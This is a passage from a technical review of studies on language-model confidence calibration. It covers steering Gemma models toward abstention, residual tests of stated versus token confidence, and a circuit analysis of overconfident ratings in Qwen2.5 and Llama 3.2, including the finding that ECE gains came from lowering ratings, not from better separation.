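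The probe's 0.66 is about what Kumaran got by combining stated and token confidence, so on these questions the probe found no information about correctness beyond what the output signals contained. A more complex probe, or one at another position, might find more, but much of the overlap between right and wrong answers here seems to come from information the model lacks.

Steering experiments support the link between confidence and commitment. Kumaran took the direction for stated confidence in Gemma 4, removed the part it shared with token confidence, and steered the model along what remained. Steering toward low confidence made the model abstain more often. In the earlier study with recalibrated models, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence, and its abstention rate fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.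 Even when the model abstained on two thirds of the questions, it was only slightly better than chance at abstaining on the ones it would have gotten wrong.

### Whether abstention is just a threshold on confidence

A decision–truth gap can arise even if confidence is purely an estimate of correctness. Perfectly calibrated scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.83, as shown earlier. If the model abstains whenever its score is below 0.5, the scores predict whether it abstains with an AUROC of 1. The gap is 0.17, about the same as the median for the reasoning models.

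Kumaran tested this rival account by treating token confidence as a measure of the model's evidence that its answer is correct. He used a regression to predict stated confidence from token confidence and kept the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted values. If stated confidence were only this evidence plus noise in the report, Kumaran argues, the residual should predict neither the decision nor correctness. For the ten-class ratings, the residual predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, slightly worse than chance.

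Stated confidence therefore contains something that correlates with commitment but not with correctness. The test rules out only noise that affects the rating and not the later decision. It doesn't show that the model has a tendency to commit that is separate from its estimate of correctness. For example, a familiar name in an answer might lead the model to overestimate the chance that the answer is correct. That error would raise both the rating and the chance of committing, so the residual would predict the decision but not correctness, even if the model were only estimating correctness and applying a threshold.

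In some cases the residual's AUROC for correctness was as low as 0.40, so wrong answers tended to have higher residual confidence than right ones. Kumaran sees this reversal as strong evidence against the threshold account, but the subtraction can also cause it. If something unrelated to correctness affects both stated confidence and token confidence, the regression subtracts part of token confidence from stated confidence. That part includes information about correctness that stated confidence never contained.

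The reverse test is more relevant to the overlap in scores between right and wrong answers. Kumaran removed the part of token confidence that the ten-class ratings could predict, and the remainder still predicted correctness with a median AUROC of 0.69. In these models, the probabilities of the answer options contained information about correctness that the stated ratings did not reflect.

### The components behind overconfident ratings

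In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the model components that raise stated confidence in wrong answers. They tested two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, the researchers copied the conversation and changed only the answer, replacing it with the correct one.

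They measured confidence just before the model wrote its rating, using logits, which are the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities:

L = mean logit of six high ratings (70 to 99) − mean logit of six low ratings (0 to 30)

If a rating had several tokens, only the first counted. On the PopQA questions, the change in L between the two versions correlated with the change in the stated number (0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama).

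Zhao and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by whether substituting the truth lowered L, raised it or barely changed it. They searched only the first group for a circuit, a small set of connected components that produces a behavior. They used an approximate method to rank the model's connections by how much each contributed to L, and took the top 3,000, less than 0.6% of the total, as the circuit. Keeping only the top 2,000 to 3,000 connections was enough to preserve 70% of the difference between the two versions, and the share leveled off above 85% as more were kept. Removing the top 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of L.

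The components that mattered most were in the middle and later layers, and many of them recurred across datasets. The researchers also replaced single components' activations with those from the correct-answer version. The largest effect came from an MLP block in layer 30 in Qwen and from an attention head in layer 14 in Llama.

The sorting affected this finding because the first group included only cases where the model had more confidence in its own wrong answer than in the truth. A circuit that explains that difference has to raise confidence in wrong answers. When the researchers searched the second group in Qwen, where the truth raised confidence, they found a circuit that shared none of its top ten components with the first. They take this as a sign that the first circuit is specific to overconfidence. But the main analysis therefore left out the components that raise confidence when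 the truth appears, so we can't use the first circuit to explain how the model rates answers in general.

### The circuit does not detect correctness

The true answer differs from the model's answer in wording and length as well as correctness, so Zhao and colleagues tried other replacements in Qwen on PopQA. The examples in the table use a question about a man's occupation, which the model had wrongly answered "architect".

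| Replacement | Mean change in L | Top ten components shared with the original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer ("politician") | −8.50 | 10 |
| Same meaning, other words ("political leader") | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer ("priest") | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length ("board game") | −8.68 | 7 |

Confidence fell by a similar amount whichever answer the researchers substituted, so the circuit doesn't detect whether an answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it expresses confidence in whatever the model has said. Kim and Kang also found that models rated their own wrong answers higher than other wrong answers, though only by 0.044. Kim and Kang didn't select questions for a fall in confidence, so the large drops in the table probably aren't typical of all wrong answers.

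A separate search for the circuit that retrieves the answer found mostly different components. The two top tens shared three components, which gives an overlap score of 0.18. This fits the view that stated confidence depends little on the computation that produces the answer, at least in the selected cases.

### A low ECE without better separation

The researchers also used the circuit to correct stated confidence on all answers, right and wrong. They replaced the activations of the circuit's top ten components with their averages from the correct-answer conversations. For Llama on PopQA, ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.018 and the Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. A model that was right 20% of the time and always stated 20% confidence would score about as well, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16, even though it would give right and wrong answers the same confidence.

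Zhao and colleagues evaluated the change with ECE, Brier scores and reliability diagrams, not AUROC. We can still use the three parts of the Brier score to limit how much the separation could have improved:

- The intervention changed the ratings and not the answers, so uncertainty stayed the same.
- Reliability is at least the square of ECE, so it was at least 0.325 before the intervention. Uncertainty minus resolution was therefore at most 0.495 − 0.325 = 0.170.
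- If reliability was close to zero afterwards, as the ECE suggests, uncertainty minus resolution was then about 0.161.

Resolution therefore rose by at most about 0.01 and may have fallen. Nearly all of the improvement came from lowering ratings that were too high.

Steering the same components at half strength gave an ECE of 0.063, worse than with ablation, but a better Brier score of 0.146. By the same calculation, resolution was about 0.02 higher with steering, meaning that the steered model separated right from wrong answers better than the ablated model did.

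Simple recalibration can lower ECE as much as steering can. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the model's stated confidence scores without changing their order. It gave Llama an ECE of 0.008 on PopQA answers not used for fitting. On MMLU, where Qwen was right 62.5% of the time, assigning every answer a confidence of 0.625 would give a Brier score of 0.234, which is better than the best steering result of 0.263.
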